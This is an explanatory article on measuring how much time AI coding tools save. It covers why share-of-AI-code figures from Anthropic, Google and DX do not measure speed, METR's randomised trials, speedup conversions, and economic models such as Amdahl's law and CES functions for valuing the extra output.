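# Measuring how much time AI coding tools save, and why the share of code they write does not show it

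## How software is made and what can be counted along the way

AI coding tools are programs that write, edit or test computer code at a developer's request. Companies that use them often describe their effect by the share of new code that AI wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts this share above 80% at that company, which makes the Claude models. Even an accurate share doesn't show how much sooner the work gets finished. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a small program by hand. With an AI tool, the code appears in a minute, and she spends the next 59 minutes reading it, correcting it and running tests. AI has written nearly all of the code and saved no time. If the checking takes ten minutes instead, the share is about the same but the job takes 11 minutes, so finding out how much time the tool saved requires timing the work.

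People use the same measurements to argue about how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic uses them as part of its evidence for such an acceleration, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls the tools' effect on developer productivity "an important input to AI R&D acceleration".

### One bug fix, from report to release

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) uses a small repair to pandas, a free library for analysing tables of data, to explain how open-source projects work. Anyone may read the code of these projects and offer to change it, and the pandas repair went through all the usual stages in public.

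A user reported in an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, that pandas gave correlations well above 1. A correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers move together and can never exceed 1, but small rounding errors had pushed some results over that limit. A contributor with the username j-hendricks wrote code that changed any result above 1 to 1 and any result below −1 to −1, along with a test that results stay within those limits.

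Developers save their work in commits. Each commit groups related changes under a short description, and the project can later undo them together. Developers usually make commits on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone. On 20 March 2025 j-hendricks opened pull request 61154, a request to add the changes to the main code, on GitHub, the website where pandas keeps its code. A maintainer, mroeschke, reviewed it and asked whether a related function needed the same repair, and j-hendricks explained why it did not. The maintainer then asked for an entry in the release notes. An intermediate version of the change added 16 lines to that file, but mroeschke wanted a single line. By 25 March the request contained 11 commits and had passed 42 automatic checks, and mroeschke merged it into the main code. The change was due to be released in version 3.0. According to pandas'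 *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), that version came out on 21 January 2026, ten months after the merge.

Each stage leaves something to count, and each count has a gap.

| Stage | What one can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Issues opened or closed | Size: one issue takes minutes, another takes days |
| Writing | Lines or characters added | Whether the code needed to be that long; the thinking and searching beforehand |
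| Commit | Commits per developer | Habit: the same work can make one commit or ten |
| Pull request | Requests opened | Whether a developer split one job into several; whether the project accepts it |
| Review | Rounds of comments, hours until approval | How much of the wait was work, and how careful the reviewer was |
| Merge | Requests merged, days from opening to merge | Faults that come to light later |
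| Release | Versions published | How much is new in them, and whether anyone uses it |

The pandas repair had such a fault. Shortly after the merge, Tom Augspurger, who works on a related library called Dask, noticed that pandas now gave wrong covariances for tables with missing values. Covariance, unlike correlation, can exceed 1, but the new lines capped both at 1. In his example, values between 2.3 and 13 all came back as 1.0. So j-hendricks opened a second issue, number 61213, and mroeschke asked for a second pull request. Augspurger also made a commit in Dask to adjust a test to the new behaviour. Because of the mistake, anyone measuring output by issues, commits or pull requests would have recorded more output.

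The public record also does not show how long j-hendricks worked. The request was merged five days after it was opened, but the work could have taken two hours or twenty. Comparing projects is even harder because their practices differ so much. Some contributors review in depth, as Becker and colleagues note, while others merge without any review.

### Three kinds of tool

AI tools enter this sequence at different points. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts them into three generations by how much of the work they take over.

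Autocomplete was the first kind of AI coding tool. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next piece of code as the developer typed. If a developer named a function "add two numbers", Copilot would propose a line that adds them, and the developer could accept it or keep typing. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers began copying code out of chat windows. Demirer and colleagues leave this practice aside because chatbots serve so many other purposes.

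Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again, while the developer watches and approves the changes. Cursor and Claude Code are well-known examples. Autonomous agents followed within months. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote computer and returns a draft pull request. The two kinds now overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

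The meaning of a count depends on the kind of tool. Autocomplete affects how developers write lines of code and leaves every later step to them. An autonomous agent makes commits and opens pull requests itself, so "commits per developer" measured human activity in 2021 but now measures a mix of human and agent activity. A study's date therefore matters too, since a 2023 trial can provide a good deal of evidence about autocomplete but very little about agents.

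### Share, time and output

Nearly every claim about AI coding tools uses one of three kinds of measure. The share of code is the percentage of some stated total of lines, characters or commits that is credited to AI. Time measures compare how long a task takes with and without AI. Output measures count what a person or team produces in a given period, such as commits per week or releases per year.

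Output is the easiest to study, because GitHub records it for everyone and nobody has to time the work. Becker and colleagues reviewed field studies of this kind, which had found increases of 14% to 51%. They object that AI can raise these numbers without developers getting more work done. It may write wordier code for the same function, or lead developers to split one pull request into several smaller ones. Their own trial, which METR ran with tools from the first half of 2025, hints at this problem. Developers wrote 47% more code when they could use AI, adjusted for how long they had expected each task to take, but they took 19% longer to finish. Line counts alone would have suggested a gain, although the 47% is a noisy estimate that could well be chance.

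Timing works best when the task is fixed in advance, so it is of little use for measuring jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick.

### Trials, intervals and comparisons over time

A developer who may choose when to use AI will probably use it where it helps most. If those tasks then go quickly, nobody can tell whether the tool was fast or the tasks were easy. A randomised trial takes the choice away. In the METR trial, 16 developers listed real issues from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard on average, and any large difference in time then comes from the permission to use AI. (It is only a permission. The developers could leave the tools alone whenever they expected no help from them.)

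A coin flip can still put more of the hard tasks in one group by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. METR's estimate that tasks took 19% longer with AI had an interval from 2% to 39% longer, which excludes zero. In a second study, which began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, so the data are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the later figures unreliable because developers' choices kept some people and tasks out of the study. A confidence interval doesn't correct for that, because it accounts only for chance.

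Researchers often cannot assign a tool at random, because a company has already given it to everyone who wanted it. Comparing output before and after adoption mixes the tool's effect with the effects of new hires, deadlines and whatever else changed that year. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted the tool. Say one firm goes from 100 merged pull requests a month to 130 after adopting, while a firm that will adopt next year goes from 90 to 100 over the same months. The estimated effect is 30 minus 10, or 20 a month. This holds only if merged pull requests would have risen by the same amount at both firms without the tool. Researchers call that assumption parallel trends, and they can check it only for the months before adoption.

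Late adopters are also getting hard to find. Demirer and colleagues worried that developers with no recorded AI use might be using it privately, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. They also ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI to check that the method does not produce gains by itself.

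### Converting between time and speed

Some studies report a change in completion time and others a speedup factor. The first is the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one:

change in time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

The speedup factor turns the fraction over, which gives the conversion:

speedup factor = time without AI ÷ time with AI = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

A task that takes 19% longer has a factor of 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84×. One that takes 18% less time has a factor of 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22×. The ends of a confidence interval convert the same way but swap places, because the longest time corresponds to the lowest speed. METR's three estimates convert as follows.

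| Developers | Change in time | Speedup factor | Interval for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84× | 0.72× to 0.98× |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | 1.22× | 0.92× to 1.61× |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | 1.04× | 0.92× to 1.18× |

As effects grow, the speedup rises much faster than the percentage of time saved. Finishing in half the time is a 2× speedup and saves 50%, while finishing in a tenth of the time is a 10× speedup and saves 90%. "50% faster" is ambiguous because it may mean half the time (2×) or 50% more work per hour (1.5×, which takes a third less time). Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" for a change in time, although the word properly refers to a rate.

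Averaging speedup factors can make a loss look like a gain. If AI cuts one one-hour task to half an hour and stretches another to two hours, the developer spends two and a half hours on two hours' work. The speedup factors are 2× and 0.5×, and their average of 1.25× suggests a gain. The changes in time are −50% and +100%, and their average of +25% correctly shows a loss. It is safer to add up the hours before calculating a speedup factor or percentage change.

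### How little the studies share a yardstick

Conversion helps only when two studies have measured the same thing, which is rare. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and listed every marker of productivity in them, from lines of code to fatigue. They found 187 different markers, of which a typical study used about five.

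Time was the most common category, but even within it the studies rarely measured the same thing. Some researchers timed tasks directly and reported seconds, hours or percentages. Others asked developers to rate their time savings on a scale or asked about them in interviews. Some measured the time until a colleague approved a pull request, and others the time until the merge, which can come later. Wittig and colleagues conclude that one can usually compare such results only by direction, faster or slower, not by size. They did not try to calculate an average effect across the literature, and readers have reason to distrust anyone who quotes one without saying what went into it.

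The choice of marker also affects the results. In the papers that set out to study productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, against 55% of those based on objective measures. Part of the gap may come from how questionnaires are worded. A developer who disagrees that a tool improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and the questionnaire has no separate option for a slowdown. The percentages are rough because several results often come from the same paper, and Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical tests on them as exploratory.

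Developers can be satisfied with a tool that they say saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied with Copilot but estimated that it saved them no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

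## What a share-of-code figure counts

Companies tend to publish the share of their code written by AI without explaining what they counted as AI-written or what total they divided it by, and these choices can change the figure greatly.

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 lines for a developer in one week. She rejects 400 and keeps 600, then rewrites 150 of those she kept. She types another 200 lines herself. The tool also writes a 500-line script to check some data once, which she never merges. A program that doesn't use AI adds a 1,000-line list of the outside packages her project uses.

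| What goes into the count | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, including the package list | 600 ÷ 1,800 | 33% |
| Merged lines without the list, rewritten lines credited to her | 450 ÷ 800 | 56% |
| Merged lines without the list, rewritten lines credited to AI | 600 ÷ 800 | 75% |
| The 75% count plus the script | 1,100 ÷ 1,300 | 85% |
| The 85% count plus the rejected drafts | 1,500 ÷ 1,700 | 88% |

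Each row fairly describes the same week. A reader needs answers to four questions to tell which row a published figure resembles.

1. What counts as written by AI? It may be a file that an agent wrote from start to finish, a line of autocomplete, or code that a person wrote with help. The software company Sonar asked developers about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 979 respondents put that share at 42% on average for 2025. Someone who typed every line after a long consultation with a chatbot could reasonably have included it.
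2. What is in the total? It may be merged lines, all new code, or even people. Meta wants 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, while Snap reports that AI generates 65% of its new code, as DevOps.com noted in *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*. If all engineers commit equal amounts, Meta could reach its target with AI involved in 49% of its code (65% × 75%) or in nearly all of it.
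3. Who decides which lines AI wrote? Some companies use logs from the tools, which miss code that developers paste in from a chat window or write with a tool the company doesn't track. Others ask developers, who have to guess.
4. What happens to code that developers reject, rewrite or throw away? Rejected drafts and one-off scripts usually push the share up. A log of accepted suggestions also credits AI with lines that the developer rewrites an hour later.

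Journalists often compare figures that differ on these points. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta is aiming for "similar levels" to Google's, although Meta's target counts engineers. EconoTimes sets Google's and Sonar's figures beside a survey for the software company New Relic, in which 67% of 200 technology managers estimated that AI generated or significantly refactored 51% to 75% of their organisations' weekly code. These three figures cover different people and different work, so their average would not describe any actual group.

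### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic's report describes its figure in unusual detail. The total is the number of lines merged to production, meaning the code that runs the company's products and systems. In May 2026, an automatic pipeline attributed more than 80% of those lines to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The total excludes drafts that engineers rejected and scripts that nobody merged. Anthropic does not explain how the pipeline treats a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then changed.

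Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The two figures are compatible. If Claude writes all of the scripts and experiments, and they have as many lines as the merged code, its 80% share of merged code becomes a 90% share of the total. But the 90% is an estimate, while the 80% was measured, and readers can easily miss the difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has the estimate in the headline and the measured share further down.

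The measured share is probably too low as a description of who writes the code. A footnote in Anthropic's report acknowledges gaps in the attribution pipeline, so some of Claude's lines count as somebody else's. The remainder also contains auto-generated files that no human wrote either. Say that out of 1,000 merged lines the pipeline credits 800 to Claude, misses another 40 of Claude's, and counts 60 that an ordinary program generated. Engineers then wrote only 100 lines by hand, and Claude wrote 840 of the 940 that came from either of them, or 89%. (The 40 and the 60 are invented. Anthropic has not published the real sizes.)

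### Google's 75%

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. He gave the figure as around 30% in 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, then 50% that autumn and 75% in April 2026.

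Pichai has kept much the same definition, which is new code that AI generated and engineers approved. That partly answers the second and fourth questions. Changes to old code may or may not count as new, and rejected drafts presumably do not count. The definition does not specify whether Google counts lines or characters, or how it credits AI code that an engineer rewrites. In 2024 most AI code came from autocomplete, but by April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who supervise teams of agents. Some of the rise from 25% to 75% may therefore reflect a change in what "generated" means.

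In October 2026 Pichai said that the percentage had lost relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, lists among its findings that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Half a year earlier, the company had put the share at 75%. Both can be true because research involves much besides writing code, but anyone who had read the 75% as a measure of speed would have expected a significant acceleration.

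### DX's figure is a survey

DX, a company that studies developer productivity at other firms, publishes a much lower share that covers hundreds of organisations. Reports differ on where the figure comes from. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI*, an account of a talk by DX's chief technology officer, Laura Tacho, implies that DX measured it. The article puts the share at 26.9% of all production code, "looking at about 4.2 million developers", and describes AI-authored code as code merged with little or no human intervention.

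In *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, Reock explains that DX asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, then averages the answers. The average was 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. Among people who use AI every day, it was 30.8%. DX plans to track AI code automatically and compare the results with the survey, but it had not done so for these figures, so nobody yet knows how far off the developers' estimates are.

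An average of developers' percentages also differs from a share of lines. Suppose one developer merges 1,000 lines, 80% of them from AI, and another merges 100 lines and uses no AI. The average of their percentages is 40%, but AI wrote 800 of the 1,100 lines, or 73%. If heavy users of AI also merge the most code, DX's method will give a lower number than Anthropic's at the same firm.

One advantage of DX's survey is that it also asks developers how much time they save. Between the last quarter of 2025 and early 2026, the reported share of AI-written code rose by more than a fifth. Reported savings rose from about 3.6 or 3.7 hours a week to about four, according to ShiftMag, roughly the same as in the second quarter of 2025. Both figures are guesses by the same developers, but even by their own estimates, the time saved had barely changed in nine months.

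### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did not name a company or say what total the 90% was a share of, and people have argued ever since about whether he was right.

The 90% forecast was wrong by a wide margin for software in general. Google, which builds its own models, reported 50% that autumn. Developers in DX's survey put their share at 22% in the last quarter of the year. Sonar's 42% is an average for all of 2025, but it includes code that AI only assisted with, and everyone in that survey had used AI at work. On average, Sonar's respondents expected the share to reach only 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

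Amodei's forecast fares best at Anthropic, but whether it came true there depends on which code is counted. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The measured share of merged lines was "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the later deadline. Missing attributions could account for the difference, so the forecast may have come true on either count, though probably late for merged code. Amodei was right about the direction of the change and, at his own company, about its approximate size. A forecaster who wants a clear verdict should specify in advance which organisation and code the forecast covers and how code will be attributed to AI.

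### Ninety per cent of the lines and none of the time

A share can mislead about time in either direction. Consider two jobs that a developer might do in the same week.

The first is a new 200-line feature that lets users export their data. By hand, she would spend 30 minutes on the design, 100 minutes typing and 50 minutes testing. With an AI tool, the design and testing take as long as before. She spends 25 minutes writing instructions and 75 minutes reading the result, correcting it and adding 20 lines of her own. Together, these steps take the same 100 minutes as typing the code by hand.

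The other job is to fix a program that crashes every few days for no obvious reason. By hand, she would need six hours to find the cause, 20 minutes to write a ten-line fix and 40 minutes to test it. An AI tool reads the logs and finds the cause in half an hour. She then writes nine of the ten lines herself and tests the fix as she would have anyway.

| | Export feature | Crash | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
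| Lines written by AI | 180 of 200 | 1 of 10 | 181 of 210 |
| AI share | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Time without AI | 3 h | 7 h | 10 h |
| Time with AI | 3 h | 1.5 h | 4.5 h |
| Change in time | 0% | −79% | −55% |

The AI's share of the code and the time it saves are both large for the week as a whole, but they come largely from different jobs. Nearly all of the AI's lines belong to a job on which it saved no time, and the entire saving comes from a job to which it contributed one line.

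Anthropic's report describes a real crash like this one. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates it would normally take two to three days. Despite the time saved, switching off one option adds almost nothing to the share of code lines credited to Claude.

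### Near the ceiling

One learns less and less from the share as it approaches 100%. Suppose engineers keep writing the same number of lines by hand while AI adds more and more on top. If total output grows to M times its old level, the handwritten part is 1 ÷ M of the total, and so

AI share = 1 − (1 ÷ M)

If people write as much code as before and the AI's code is all additional, doubling the total output gives an AI share of 50%. Five times the output gives 80%, ten times gives 90%, and a hundred times gives 99%. The move from 90% to 99% looks modest on a chart but represents another tenfold increase in code. Small errors in attributing code also distort the inferred increase more as the share rises. At a true share of 98%, output is 50 times its old level, but a company that mislabelled one line in a hundred would report 97% or 99%, from which a reader would infer 33 times or 100 times.

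The opposite assumption, that AI only replaces typing and total output stays the same, leads to a similar problem. Once the share is near 100%, developers spend their remaining hours deciding what to build, instructing the AI and checking its work. Better tools may still shorten all of these tasks, but the share can hardly rise any further.

### Eight times the lines

Growth beyond that point shows up only in the volume of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The opening of the same report instead compares today's output with 2021–2025. The 2024 baseline fits the company's data better, since lines per engineer held steady through 2024 and only began to climb in 2025.

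The share of code that AI writes and the amount of code each person produces can change at different rates. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed Anthropic's figures in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. Lines per person were 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He estimates that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period. If so, its share cannot have doubled since then, although lines per person more than tripled.

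The two figures together also give a rough check on the 80%. If an engineer now merges eight lines for each one merged in 2024, and the pipeline attributes 80% of them to Claude, 1.6 lines remain. Taken at face value, this would mean engineers write up to 60% more by hand than they did before they had agents. That is hard to believe at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. More likely, much of the remainder is Claude's unattributed work and auto-generated files, which Anthropic names as the weak points of its measurement.

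Anthropic warns that eightfold growth in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to pad their code. Engineers may still be merging code of little value, or the AI may use more lines to do the same thing.

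Kwa gives examples of low-value code from METR, where he works. His colleagues have had AI diagram every dependency between the tasks in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have written such code by hand. It may be of some use, but a line of it is worth less than a line of the code people used to find time to write.

### Is AI code wordier?

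The best available evidence on length is still METR's 2025 trial, with its uncertain estimate of 47% more code. Kwa later reanalyzed the trial by comparing how many lines were added by the ten developers who had completed issues both with and without permission to use AI. He estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), but calls this estimate sketchy.

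Both estimates come from one small trial, so they don't confirm each other. They also don't show whether the extra lines come from wordier code or from code that does more, since a developer with an AI tool may add tests or handle a rare case that she would otherwise have skipped. The tools date from early 2025, and newer models may write more or less concise code.

If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as long for the same function, its eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the count should have included most of the wordiness by then. Output has tripled since, though in his experience the newest models are not much wordier than their predecessors. His argument is sensible, but he notes that it could fail if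 engineers who produce code very fast stop reading it and so don't notice that it has become bloated. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the length of a sample of similar features from 2024 and 2026.

### What a rising share does show

A rising share is some evidence that developers have adopted AI and come to trust it, especially when it counts merged code, which somebody has usually had to approve. Reock points out that better models don't raise the share by themselves, since developers first have to change how they work and gain confidence in the results. In DX's survey, the share among daily users rose from 24.1% to 30.8% in one quarter, while people who used AI weekly or monthly reported smaller increases. At Anthropic, the share rose from the low single digits to above 80% in about fifteen months, so engineers there plainly no longer write most of their code by hand.

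A high share of AI-written code is weaker evidence that engineers trust the tool when management wants that share to rise. An engineer at Meta who uses AI for most of her commits may trust it, or she may be meeting the company's target. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reported that employees were sharing jokes about how bad the company's AI is at writing code while Pichai was announcing the 75% figure. People who gladly adopt a tool can also be wrong about how much it helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about as much.

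## Choosing which time saving to measure

Developers do different tasks with AI than they would without it. They do more of whatever the tool makes quick, and they take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The amount of time saved therefore depends on which set of tasks one times.

A hypothetical developer spends half of an eight-hour day coding and half in meetings. AI makes her coding four times as fast but leaves the meetings unchanged. METR uses a day like this to illustrate a gain of 2.5×, but 1.6× and 2× are equally defensible. It is realistic for the meetings to stay the same. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes a study by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues in which, among workers with access to an AI tool, those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a 25% cut, but about as long in meetings as before.

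### One day, three answers

In a May 2026 note, METR defines three kinds of uplift. "Old tasks" are the work a person would do in a typical day before AI, and "new tasks" are the work she chooses once she has AI, including anything she still does by hand.

- Uplift on old tasks is the speedup factor for the old day's work. The developer's four hours of coding now take one hour and her meetings still take four, so the eight-hour day shrinks to five hours. The uplift is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6×.
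- Uplift on new tasks is the speedup factor for the new day's work. Suppose she still splits her time evenly. Her four hours of coding produce what used to take 16 hours, and the meetings add four, so the new day would have taken 20 hours without AI. The uplift is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5×.
- Uplift in value is the value of the new day's work divided by the value of the old day's. It depends on how much the extra code is worth when she attends no more meetings than before. Under a common formula from economics, four times the code with the same meetings is worth twice as much, which makes the uplift 2×.

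METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three always fall in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

With AI, the developer finishes her old eight-hour day's work in five hours. She could spend the other three on more of the same mix of tasks and end the day with 1.6 times as much of everything, worth 1.6 times as much. If she divides her time differently, she must expect the result to be worth even more, so the value of her day's work rises to at least 1.6 times what it was.

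The upper limit comes from her workday before she had AI. The new day's work would have taken her 20 hours without AI, so in eight hours she could have done two-fifths of it, for two-fifths of the value. She chose different work, which must have been worth at least that much, so the new day's work is worth at most 2.5 times the old day's.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind METR's note. The proof assumes that people use their time as well as possible before and after they get AI, and that they judge value by the same standard throughout. It also assumes that value grows in proportion to the work, so that 1.6 times as much of everything is worth 1.6 times as much.

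Value often has no natural unit, so Cunningham and Whitfill also define it in terms of time. They ask how long the developer would have needed without AI to produce something as valuable as the new day's work. In the example, she would have needed 16 hours, twice a normal day. That is less than the 20 hours she would have needed to copy the new day exactly, because with coding so slow, she would have written less code and held more meetings.

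### When the order fails

Real people may not meet these conditions. METR points out that people divide their time according to the speedup they perceive, which may differ from the actual speedup. Someone may also use a tool that slows her down today because she expects to get better at it. Employers find it hard to reward exactly the work they want, and two researchers can divide the same day into different tasks.

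If such distortions are large enough, the uplift on new tasks can be smaller than the uplift on old tasks. Suppose the developer's company fills her spare time with meetings, so that she now codes for one hour and sits in meetings for seven. Without AI, this day would have taken 4 + 7 = 11 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 11 ÷ 8, or about 1.4×, compared with 1.6× on old tasks. By the formula that gave 2× before, value is only 1.3 times what it was, because she produces no more code than she used to and the additional meetings are worth less than the code she could have written.

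### Old baskets and new baskets

Economists have long faced the same problem in measuring inflation. Shoppers buy more of whatever becomes relatively cheap, so the measured change in prices depends on which basket of goods economists use. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) describes the two standard choices. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at new and old prices, and a Paasche index does the same for the new basket.

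In the example, hours take the place of prices. The old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, so the Laspeyres index is 5/8, or 0.625. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 20 before, so the Paasche index is 8/20, or 0.4. The reciprocals of these indexes are the earlier 1.6× and 2.5×.

Uplift in value corresponds to a cost-of-living index, which compares the cost of keeping the same standard of living at old and new prices. As Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, the Russian economist Konüs showed in 1924 how the two baskets set bounds on this index. Diewert also recommends taking the geometric mean of the two indexes (the square root of their product), which should be close to the true index if the two are not too far apart. For the developer this gives √(1.6 × 2.5) = 2×. This matches the value figure exactly because she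 splits her time evenly, but in other cases the match would only be approximate.

The compromise fails when people start buying something they never bought before. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A family that never bought gold is no richer when measured by its old basket. Suppose it now spends 1% of its income on gold goods. Those goods would have cost its entire income at the old price, so the family seems almost twice as rich when measured by its new basket. Averaging the two results gives a poor measure of how much the family enjoys its gold goods.

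### Amdahl's law

The calculation for old tasks is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the old working time becomes β times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (s/β + (1 − s))

For the developer, this is 1 ÷ (0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6×. Making the coding ten times as fast instead of four times raises the result only to 1.8×. Even if the code appeared instantly, she would still have four hours of meetings, so she could never finish the old day's work more than twice as fast. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − s), which depends only on the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

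The law comes from Amdahl (1967), who was sceptical of machines that link many processors to work in parallel. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step at a time. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless the sequential part improves by nearly as much. The developer is in a similar position. With coding at 4×, halving her meetings would cut what used to be a day's work to three hours, a speedup of 2.7×, which is more than even infinitely fast coding could achieve alone.

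Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a more powerful computer run a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, rather than the same problem in less time. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues used 1,024 processors on three programs whose sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives maximum speedups of roughly 110× to 200× for such programs, but they achieved more than 1,000×. Gustafson held the running time fixed and calculated how long the bigger problem would have taken on a single processor. The same method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5× for the developer.

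Amdahl's calculation therefore matches uplift on old tasks, and Gustafson's matches uplift on new tasks. Neither measures the value of solving the bigger problem. A simulation with a thousand times as many points may be far more useful than the original, or it may give nearly the same answer.

### What the extra code is worth

Economists use a production function to calculate the value that comes from given amounts of different inputs. The 2× figure comes from a simple one called Cobb-Douglas:

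value = code^0.5 × meetings^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time the developer spent on each activity before AI. If she produces four times as much code and attends the same meetings, the value doubles (4^0.5 = 2). Each further increase in code adds less value unless meetings increase too. Under this function, she does best if she keeps splitting her time evenly, however fast coding becomes, so the function is consistent with the even split used for the 2.5× figure.

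Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to how well code can make up for a lack of meetings. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function leaves the answer open:

value = [s × code^ρ + (1 − s) × meetings^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As before, *s* is the old share of time spent coding, and code and meetings are measured as multiples of their old amounts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how strongly people shift toward an input when it takes less time. If the time needed per unit of code falls by 1% relative to meetings, the developer raises her ratio of code to meetings by about σ%.

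When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Kwa compares them to left and right shoes, since more of one is of little use without the other. Code and meetings are complements if a team has to meet to approve every feature. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Code and meetings would be substitutes if developers could build a quick prototype instead of meeting to discuss how the feature should look.

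Cunningham derives the uplift in value for someone who divides her time as well as possible:

uplift in value = [(1 − s) + s × β^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The exponent is undefined at σ = 1 because it involves dividing by zero, but the result approaches the Cobb-Douglas value as σ approaches 1. The rows below show the results for the developer's day, all with a 1.6× uplift on old tasks.

| σ | Best hours of coding per day | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
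|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.6 | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 2× | 2.5× |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.5× | 3.4× |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 8 | 4× | 4× |

If coding and meetings are perfect complements, she codes less than before and spends the saved time in meetings, because meetings limit how much she gets done. If they are perfect substitutes, she stops going to meetings and codes all day.

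Cunningham notes that we can also estimate the elasticity, σ, from how people divided their time before and after AI. If a developer chose her own hours and her coding fell from four hours to under three, she would be treating code and meetings as complements.

Most published elasticities are for inputs other than coding and meetings. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth use an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. In the example, that range would give an uplift in value of about 1.8×. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production, which would give 1.7× if it also applied to coding and meetings.

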